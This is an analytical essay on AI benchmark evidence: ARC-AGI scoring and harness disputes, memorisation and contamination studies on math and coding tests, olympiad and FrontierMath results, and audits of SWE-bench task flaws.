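Test-time training was the breakthrough method in 2024. A neural network normally stops learning before it is tested. In test-time training, it trains further on the demonstrations of each new puzzle, often with altered copies of them, before answering. The 2024 winner used this method to solve 53.5% of the private tasks, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes that competition as the first in which deep learning did well.

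Reasoning models such as o3 write out long chains of intermediate steps, in which they can try a rule and replace it if it doesn't fit. These chains vary enormously in length. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that on one puzzle Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens and the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Running reasoning models was expensive at first. ARC Prize put o3's cost at $2,680 for 100 tasks with six attempts at each, and also tried 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives costs of about $4,500 per task for o3 and $12 for GPT-5.2 a year later, but attributes much of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel.

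CompressARC solved only 20% of the public evaluation tasks, much less than other systems, but this may be the most impressive result by Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which rewards learning from little experience. CompressARC is a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers. It starts from random values for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone, taking about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. It had no earlier experience apart from what its designers built into its structure.

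### Longer chains of steps in ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the colored grids, but its rules often change with the context or take several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. People need about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the first test. At least two people solved each task, but Vahdati and colleagues report that the average test-taker solved 60%.

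The winner of the 2025 competition, the NVARC team, solved 24% at $0.20 per task. It had trained its model on large numbers of artificial puzzles and added test-time training. The company Poetiq instead wrote software that makes an existing model repeatedly check and revise its candidate solutions. ARC Prize (2025) verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Within months, newer models scored higher without such software.

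Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between the first test and the second, whatever the method. They took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", that is, in combining known operations in new ways. That claim soon became outdated, at least for the leading models. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

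### ARC-AGI-3 and its squared score

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting and use what they learn in later, harder levels.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a person needs *h* actions for a level and the system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is

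(*h* / *a*)².

If the person needs 10 actions and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25%. Squaring penalizes systems that win by trying everything. A system that needs 100 actions would score 1% under this formula, but ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, so this one would be stopped after 50 and score zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system that finishes three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. A system can therefore score low even if it completes most or all of the levels.

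Accounts differ on which human player sets the baseline because ARC Prize changed it. When the test came out in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median player among those who completed each level, because one lucky early choice could influence the old baseline too much. The new baseline was in place by April, before any system did well, and applies to the results in the table from July onward.

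The same announcement raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient level can make up for a poor one. A system can therefore total 100% without matching the median person on every level, although ARC Prize describes a 100% total as meaning that it did. ARC Prize says that the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. That is plausible for the systems of that spring, but the effect on a strong system could be much larger. If the second-best person took 20 actions on a level, the median person 30 and the system 25, the system's score for the level would rise from 64% to the new maximum of 115%.

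ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one. The 100% is therefore a group's result, like the vote of five people in GLUE. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games give a better idea of how a typical person does. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

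### The harness dispute

A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines, among other things, what the model remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize said at the launch that its official leaderboard would not use harnesses made for the test, because they add human intelligence to the model's. It had evidence that such harnesses don't generalize. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

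In July OpenAI objected that even the plain official setup was holding its model back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

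The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official setup. If the two settings had tripled that score as well, it would have been in the low twenties, still behind Opus 5.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's objection. He told apart harnesses made for the benchmark, which he ruled out, from general settings that any customer can use, which he considered fair as long as testers report them and their cost. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two setups. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, among others:

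| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made far more difference here than extra reasoning did. The 99.9% score is the best of six settings, and ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% may be noise.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement for two months, and a difference in harness can't explain it.

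The Standard harness figure is better for ranking models, because that harness treats all companies' models alike. The Provider Adapter figure seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

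GPT-6.2's 100% probably came from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that results may come from either harness, and it doesn't specify which one GPT-6.2 used. But it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's Provider Adapter run.

### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize wrote in its September post that before the launch it had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a system that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person.

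The hypothesis was wrong by a wide margin for this test. ARC Prize now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. It adds that brute-force methods still waste actions.

The size of Astra's lead is less certain. ARC Prize paid people $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, so players had little reason to think hard before each move. (OpenAI says that models aren't told how they will be scored either.) The measure doesn't count thinking for either side, and a model may do much more of it between moves than a person would have patience for.

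### What still supports the critics

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes inside a game, not the prior knowledge and training that Chollet's definition of intelligence includes. A system that had practised on thousands of similar games might learn a new one in very few moves and still be an inefficient learner. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* recognized this danger, and ARC Prize tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test, but outsiders can't inspect what a company trained its models on. Astra's result therefore shows that it adapts quickly to new games of this type, but doesn't show how much training it needed to do so.

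**Knowledge-dependent overfitting.** Keeping test tasks private doesn't stop a system from practising on very similar ones. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on its successful reasoning, possibly millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this, deliberate or not, has happened with the first two tests. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colors, yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does.

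This is convincing evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, which is unsurprising because hundreds of them are public. It is little help in estimating how much they raised the score, and *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that it cannot measure the effect. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to reduce the problem by making the private games unlike the public ones.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of two models that had scored below 0.5%. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false rule that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough for the error not to matter, but on the next level it kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply.

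A model can make this sort of mistake and still answer a single puzzle correctly. It is much harder to get through every level of a game with a false theory, so the recordings are better evidence against those two models than against Astra. Astra's notes also suggest that it had worked out the rules. In its own shorthand, it recorded where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. In a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program for a maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. None of this proves that all the rules it worked out were the intended ones.

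**Poor transfer between the tests.** Some models that did well on the first ARC could hardly play the games at all:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87.2% | 52.6% | 0.32% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |

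The models in the last two rows tie on the first test and are two points apart on the second, yet one scores about 28 times as high as the other on the third. Different harnesses may explain part of that gap, and the squared score exaggerates differences among weak players. Even so, the puzzle scores were a very poor predictor of how these models would cope with an unfamiliar game. This supports the old complaint that skill at a known type of task is weak evidence of skill at new ones.

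Astra's jump may not have carried over to other work either. TNW reports that Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 61 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus bonuses, but most human attempts fail. If people finished the semi-private games as often as the public ones, each finished game would cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the electricity a brain uses, 0.067 cents per game, but this counts only energy for the human and the full retail price for Astra. Cost is the weakest of these points because it isn't part of Chollet's definition and the price of solving the first ARC fell several hundredfold in a year.

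### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

Each time systems did well on one ARC test, a harder one appeared. This looks like the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. But what ARC Prize and Chollet had said beforehand is partial evidence that they weren't doing this.

Neither ARC-AGI-2 nor ARC-AGI-3 was simply a response to high AI scores on the previous test. According to Vahdati and colleagues, Chollet announced ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, two years before o3. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, when scores on ARC-AGI-2 were still low.

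In 2019, Chollet had high hopes for what a human-level score on the first ARC would mean. In December 2024, in the post that reported o3's result, he said AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This new standard is reasonable, but he stated it only once a system was doing well on the old one.

The record is better for ARC-AGI-3, though not perfect. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it had made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The April paper does not contain that warning. But in March, The Decoder reported Chollet's argument that a true AGI would eventually solve the test because ordinary people can, which makes success necessary for AGI but not sufficient. However, ARC Prize had also presented its human data as the "receipt" for the claim that AGI didn't exist yet, so readers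 could understandably have thought that matching those data would be proof of AGI.

ARC Prize changed its rules in the AI systems' favor. It began comparing them with a median human player instead of a strong one, and it began listing scores obtained with companies' own memory settings. It probably would not have made either change if it were trying to deny AI a success.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may look back and conclude that AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with Astra, as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but did not call Astra AGI. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for AGI was still lacking.

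ARC Prize says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Few ordinary people find either easy. If the next benchmark requires them, ARC Prize will have dropped the standard Chollet set in 2024, that tasks should be easy for ordinary people, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.

### The 2019 claims

Chollet's claim that existing methods seemed unable to make progress on ARC was right at the time. The best score a year later was about 20%, and deep learning didn't do well until 2024. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest language models still did poorly on the first ARC in March 2026 if they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Chollet had allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalize better, so later successes don't refute him, though they do refute anyone who used his test to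 argue that neural networks never would.

He was only partly right to recommend program synthesis. Searching for a rule and checking it against the demonstrations was useful, and Poetiq's software does something similar. But the hand-built language of grid operations, which he considered critical, wasn't necessary. ARC Prize now describes a model's chain of reasoning as a program written in ordinary language. That would make his recommendation right, but only if "program" covers almost any reasoning.

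The boldest claim was that a human-level solver could take on a wide range of other tasks after a few demonstrations. Human level has no single score here, since two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks, while crowd workers in a study that Vahdati and colleagues cite averaged 77% on the public ones. Grok 4.5 scored 87%, above the crowd workers' average, but only 0.32% on games that ordinary people finish about two times in five. The games come without demonstrations, so this isn't quite the test Chollet described, but it is strong evidence that solving ARC doesn't bring the broad ability he hoped for. Language models had also become useful for many kinds of work well before any of them did well on ARC. The evidence favors Chollet's own caution about the claim over the claim itself.

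## Memorised answers and altered problems

Keeping ARC's test puzzles private didn't stop companies' models from practising on similar ones. Many mathematics and coding tests are more exposed, because their questions are on the web with the answers. Critics suspected that high scores on them came from memory, which can mean several things:

| What the training data contained | What the model could do without working out the solution | Where it should then do worse |
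|---|---|---|
| The test question and its answer | Repeat the answer | The same question with other numbers |
| A near-copy with other names and numbers | Follow the known steps with the new numbers | New questions that need different steps |
| Many problems of the same type | Apply a familiar method | Problems that change the usual rules |

A near-copy of a test problem in the training data is a borderline case of contamination, because pupils also learn by practising on the same type of problem. Such practice makes a score misleading only if people take the score as evidence of reasoning beyond that type.

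### GPT-4 and the date of a problem

A model can't have memorised a problem written after its training data ended, which for GPT-4 was September 2021. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a 2023 post by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites Horace He's test of GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets had been equally hard for it, the chance of all ten successes being on the old problems would have been about 1 in 185,000.

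The recent problems might have been harder, so Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Codeforces is unlikely to have changed its standards in that week. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, without web access.

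This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised old Codeforces solutions, at least in part. It doesn't show that OpenAI published an inflated coding score, because OpenAI had used recent Codeforces problems, on which GPT-4 did very badly. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about the other exams, most of which were publicly available. OpenAI had checked these by taking three random strings of 50 characters from each question and searching the training data for them. That search could miss a copy with different names and numbers. These exams couldn't be divided neatly by date, so their suspicion remained untested.

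*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) studied GPT models on Codeforces and on Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. The models' success was related to a problem's release date and to its popularity on GitHub, where programmers share code. Popular problems may be easier, so the sudden drop in success on problems released after the training data ended is better evidence of memorisation.

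A recently posted problem may still be an old one. Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 performed at roughly human level on 100 problems that LeetCode, a site for practising job interviews, had posted after October 2022. But LeetCode often takes its questions from real interviews, and some may have been on the web for years. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on programming contests and keeps adding new problems.

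### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that this exam, unlike the others, had probably been new to the model. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, questioned the comparison group instead. He estimated these percentiles for the same answers:

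| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking the exam in July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez gives both figures for the whole exam in the last row. The 90th percentile fits a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam.

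Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve, because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject his conclusion. Still, the critics were right that the percentile was too flattering, because people who have mostly failed before are a poor standard for a claim about lawyers. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded. None of this suggests that GPT-4 had memorised the exam.

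### Why the new problems must be equally hard

Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 old problems right but only 84 of 100 new ones. The gap could be luck. Its typical error is

√(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points,

so a gap of at least 8 points, in one direction or the other, would occur about 8% of the time even if the model were equally good at both sets. If each set had 1,000 problems and the percentages stayed the same, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

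But two very different models could still produce these scores:

- **A model with memory.** It can work out 84% of the problems in either set, and it has memorised the answers to a random half of the old ones. On the old set it scores 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.84 = 92%.
- **A model without memory.** It solves 92% of problems with small numbers and 72% of problems with large ones. All the old problems have small numbers, but 40% of the new ones have large numbers. On the new set it scores 0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.72 = 84%.

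The gap is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Easier new problems can also hide memorisation. If the first model could work out 92% of them, its gap would disappear even though it had memorised half the old set. Researchers can check difficulty by giving both sets to people, or to a model trained before the old test was published.

### A new version of GSM8K

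GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, usually in several steps. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

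They matched the new problems to GSM8K's in number of steps and size of answers, then checked the difficulty in several ways. People trying to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two older models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but both models were weak, so this check was not very sensitive.

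The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every version in several families of smaller models, including Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's, did worse on them. The leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, so the critics were wrong about the scores that attracted the most attention, though they were right about some others.

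Even the models with inflated scores could do much of the mathematics. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop. Its developer probably did not keep test questions out of the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

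They also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K questions, a rough sign that it had been trained on them. Models more likely to generate the text tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Some models didn't fit this pattern, so contamination was probably only part of the cause of the gaps. The Llemma models had been trained on a few of the questions but showed almost no gap, while another model had a large gap but no clear sign of having been trained on them. Its developer may have trained it on similar material, and developers can also inflate a score by choosing whichever version of a model does best on the test.

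### GSM-Symbolic and the small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with extra conditions, and others with a remark that shouldn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185.

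These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the language models of the day could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data, and they doubted that more training data would help. But their results varied a lot by model. Changing the names and numbers in problems made no real difference to GPT-4o's performance, and o1-preview did about as well with two extra conditions as without them.

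Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the versions with new numbers could be harder than the originals. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is most of the model's actual 5.9-point drop, but it comes from a single template.

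They also argued that Apple shouldn't have been surprised that scores varied between the 50 versions. If a model gets 74% of questions right, its score will vary by about 4 points from one set of 100 to the next through chance alone. Apple's team conceded that the score drops it reported would not be statistically significant under these critics' assumptions, but it didn't accept the assumptions.

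Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the openly available models. After they allowed for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. They confirmed that the new versions contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. When they tried four other formats, with reworded instructions and worked examples, five of the eight models showed no significant change under any of them.

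Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 20 models, so some of the drops are probably real. Drops that aren't significant may be real too, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. But the results don't support a general conclusion about language models. The problem may be worse in other languages. Mila's page on the researcher Kosei Uemura describes a similar test in nine languages, in which changing the digits caused large drops in many of those with little training data.

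**Irrelevant remarks.** The drops here are far too large to be due to chance or bigger numbers. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 LessWrong post, examines whether the remarks were irrelevant. Apple hadn't released these questions, so the post tested models with new remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 itself did much worse with the remarks added, as in the original experiment. But many of the remarks could reasonably affect the answer. In one, a later review had found that three of a player's three-point baskets were worth only two points.

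GPT-5.5 judged 117 of the 945 remarks to be truly irrelevant. The three models lost 0 to 2 points on the questions with those remarks, too little to distinguish from zero. Since GPT-4o is one of the models Apple tested, this result weakens Apple's explanation even for 2024.

But the filtering may have made the test too easy. A language model chose which remarks to keep, and it may have thrown out the ones that confuse language models. When another model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, although the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. Some of Apple's published examples also show models making plain errors. Small kiwis were left out of a count of kiwis, and o1-preview once used last year's prices to calculate what someone should pay now. Apple was right that such remarks misled the models of 2024, but it probably overestimated how often. The newer models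 seem to ignore remarks that are clearly irrelevant.

### Familiar tasks with different rules

A model can answer fresh questions with new numbers by using a method that works only under the usual rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested for this by changing the rules of 11 tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to use an invented version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero.

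In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 14, you add 7 and 4 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over. You write 2, carry 1, and get 42. A model that still adds in base 10 will give 41. To make sure failures didn't just come from misunderstanding the instructions, Wu's team also asked an easier question about each new rule, such as which number comes next when counting in base 9.

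GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than guessing on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also often relied on narrow procedures. This explanation is well supported and more careful than Apple's. A drop in performance doesn't show that a model can't reason, since most people would also make more mistakes doing arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10.

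Valmeekam and colleagues disguised Blocksworld, a planning task in which a system has to find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. They replaced the names of the moves with words such as "attack" and "feast" but kept the logic the same, so an ordinary planning program would do equally well on both versions. In their 2024 tests, language models that answered directly solved hardly any of the disguised problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons step by step before answering, solved about half of them, compared with nearly all of the ordinary ones. Step-by-step reasoning had made the model much less dependent on familiar words, but it still relied on them considerably.

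Training a model to reason doesn't always solve the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning on questions containing rules that contradicted known facts. One model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the other's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models tended to rely on what they had memorised. Both were small, so this is weak evidence about leading models.

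### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 another Apple team, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

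The models solved small puzzles well, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Apple's team took these results as a sign of basic limits in how such models reason.

Some of the failures had simpler explanations. Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus as its co-author. It pointed out that a full list of moves for the largest puzzles could exceed the models' limit on output. When asked for a short program that would print the moves instead, models could write one. One of the other puzzles, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Apple had included such cases and counted them as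 failures. (Lawsen had meant the reply partly as a joke, and it contained mistakes of its own, but these puzzles really are impossible.)

Rare errors also add up in any long answer that has to be entirely right, such as a long list of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete all 1,023 moves correctly only about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36).

Output limits and rare slips can't explain the whole result, though. A model could get through dozens of moves in the Tower of Hanoi yet fail a solvable river puzzle that needed only 11. Apple suggested that the web has many more worked examples of the Tower of Hanoi, which is plausible. The paper therefore partly supports the claim that these models depended on familiar puzzles. It offers much weaker support for the claim about a basic limit, because impossible puzzles, output limits and small slips contributed to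 the collapse to zero along with reasoning errors.

### New and unsolved mathematics

If models could only repeat steps from their training data, they should do badly on difficult, previously unpublished problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year for the world's best school students, who must write full proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The competition's own graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

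Memorised answers can't account for correct proofs of new olympiad problems. The models had surely been trained on many earlier problems, but students practise on those too. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and it is hard to exclude such proofs from that definition.

The hardest part of FrontierMath, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set. Epoch had found many errors in the original problems, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

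Contamination is a reasonable worry because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions. But Epoch held some back, and a model that gets nearly every problem right must have solved nearly all of those too. A correct final answer is still weaker evidence than a proof, since a model can sometimes guess the answer without being able to justify it.

A problem that is really unsolved has no answer to leak. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a public website tracks. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions by searching published papers, which was useful to mathematicians but wasn't the same as solving the problems.

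But language models have since solved problems that really were open, which refutes the broad claim that systems built on them can only reproduce answers they have seen. A skeptic can still say that the new proofs combine known methods, which is probably often true. To make that claim testable, the skeptic would have to name a problem that known methods can't solve.

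## From passing coding tests to usable software

Code that does what someone asked may still be unusable because it breaks another part of the program or because other developers can't maintain it, whereas a proof of an open problem only has to be correct. Critics such as Narayanan doubted that exam scores translate into professional work, and programming offers plenty of evidence on this question, both from tests and from people doing their jobs.

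### How SWE-bench scores a system

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each problem comes from an "issue", a report on GitHub that describes a bug or asks for a feature, and that a developer has since dealt with. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix.
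2. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. The evaluators run two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything the tests cover.
4. The patch counts as a solution only if every test passes.

The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. Some of the rest were ambiguous or impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score on those 500 was 80.9%.

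A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, look beyond test results to whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are also small. In a sample of 95, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

### Two audits

The top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting the score. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

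In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the original developer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the model receives a description of only one.

Faults like these make models look worse than they are, but they can also inflate the score of a model that saw the solutions in training. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so if no fair attempt could pass them, the highest score possible without contamination would be about 84%, barely above what the leading models already had. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the issue didn't, along with the later software version that introduced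 it. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of the official fixes, which is strong evidence of contamination.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Its current *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the whole benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's audit may still have missed many flaws, since it covered only problems that a model often failed. Tests that are too lenient accept bad patches, so most of these tests would be in problems left out of the audit.

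OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found that 27.4% were broken, and a separate review by engineers had found 34.1%.

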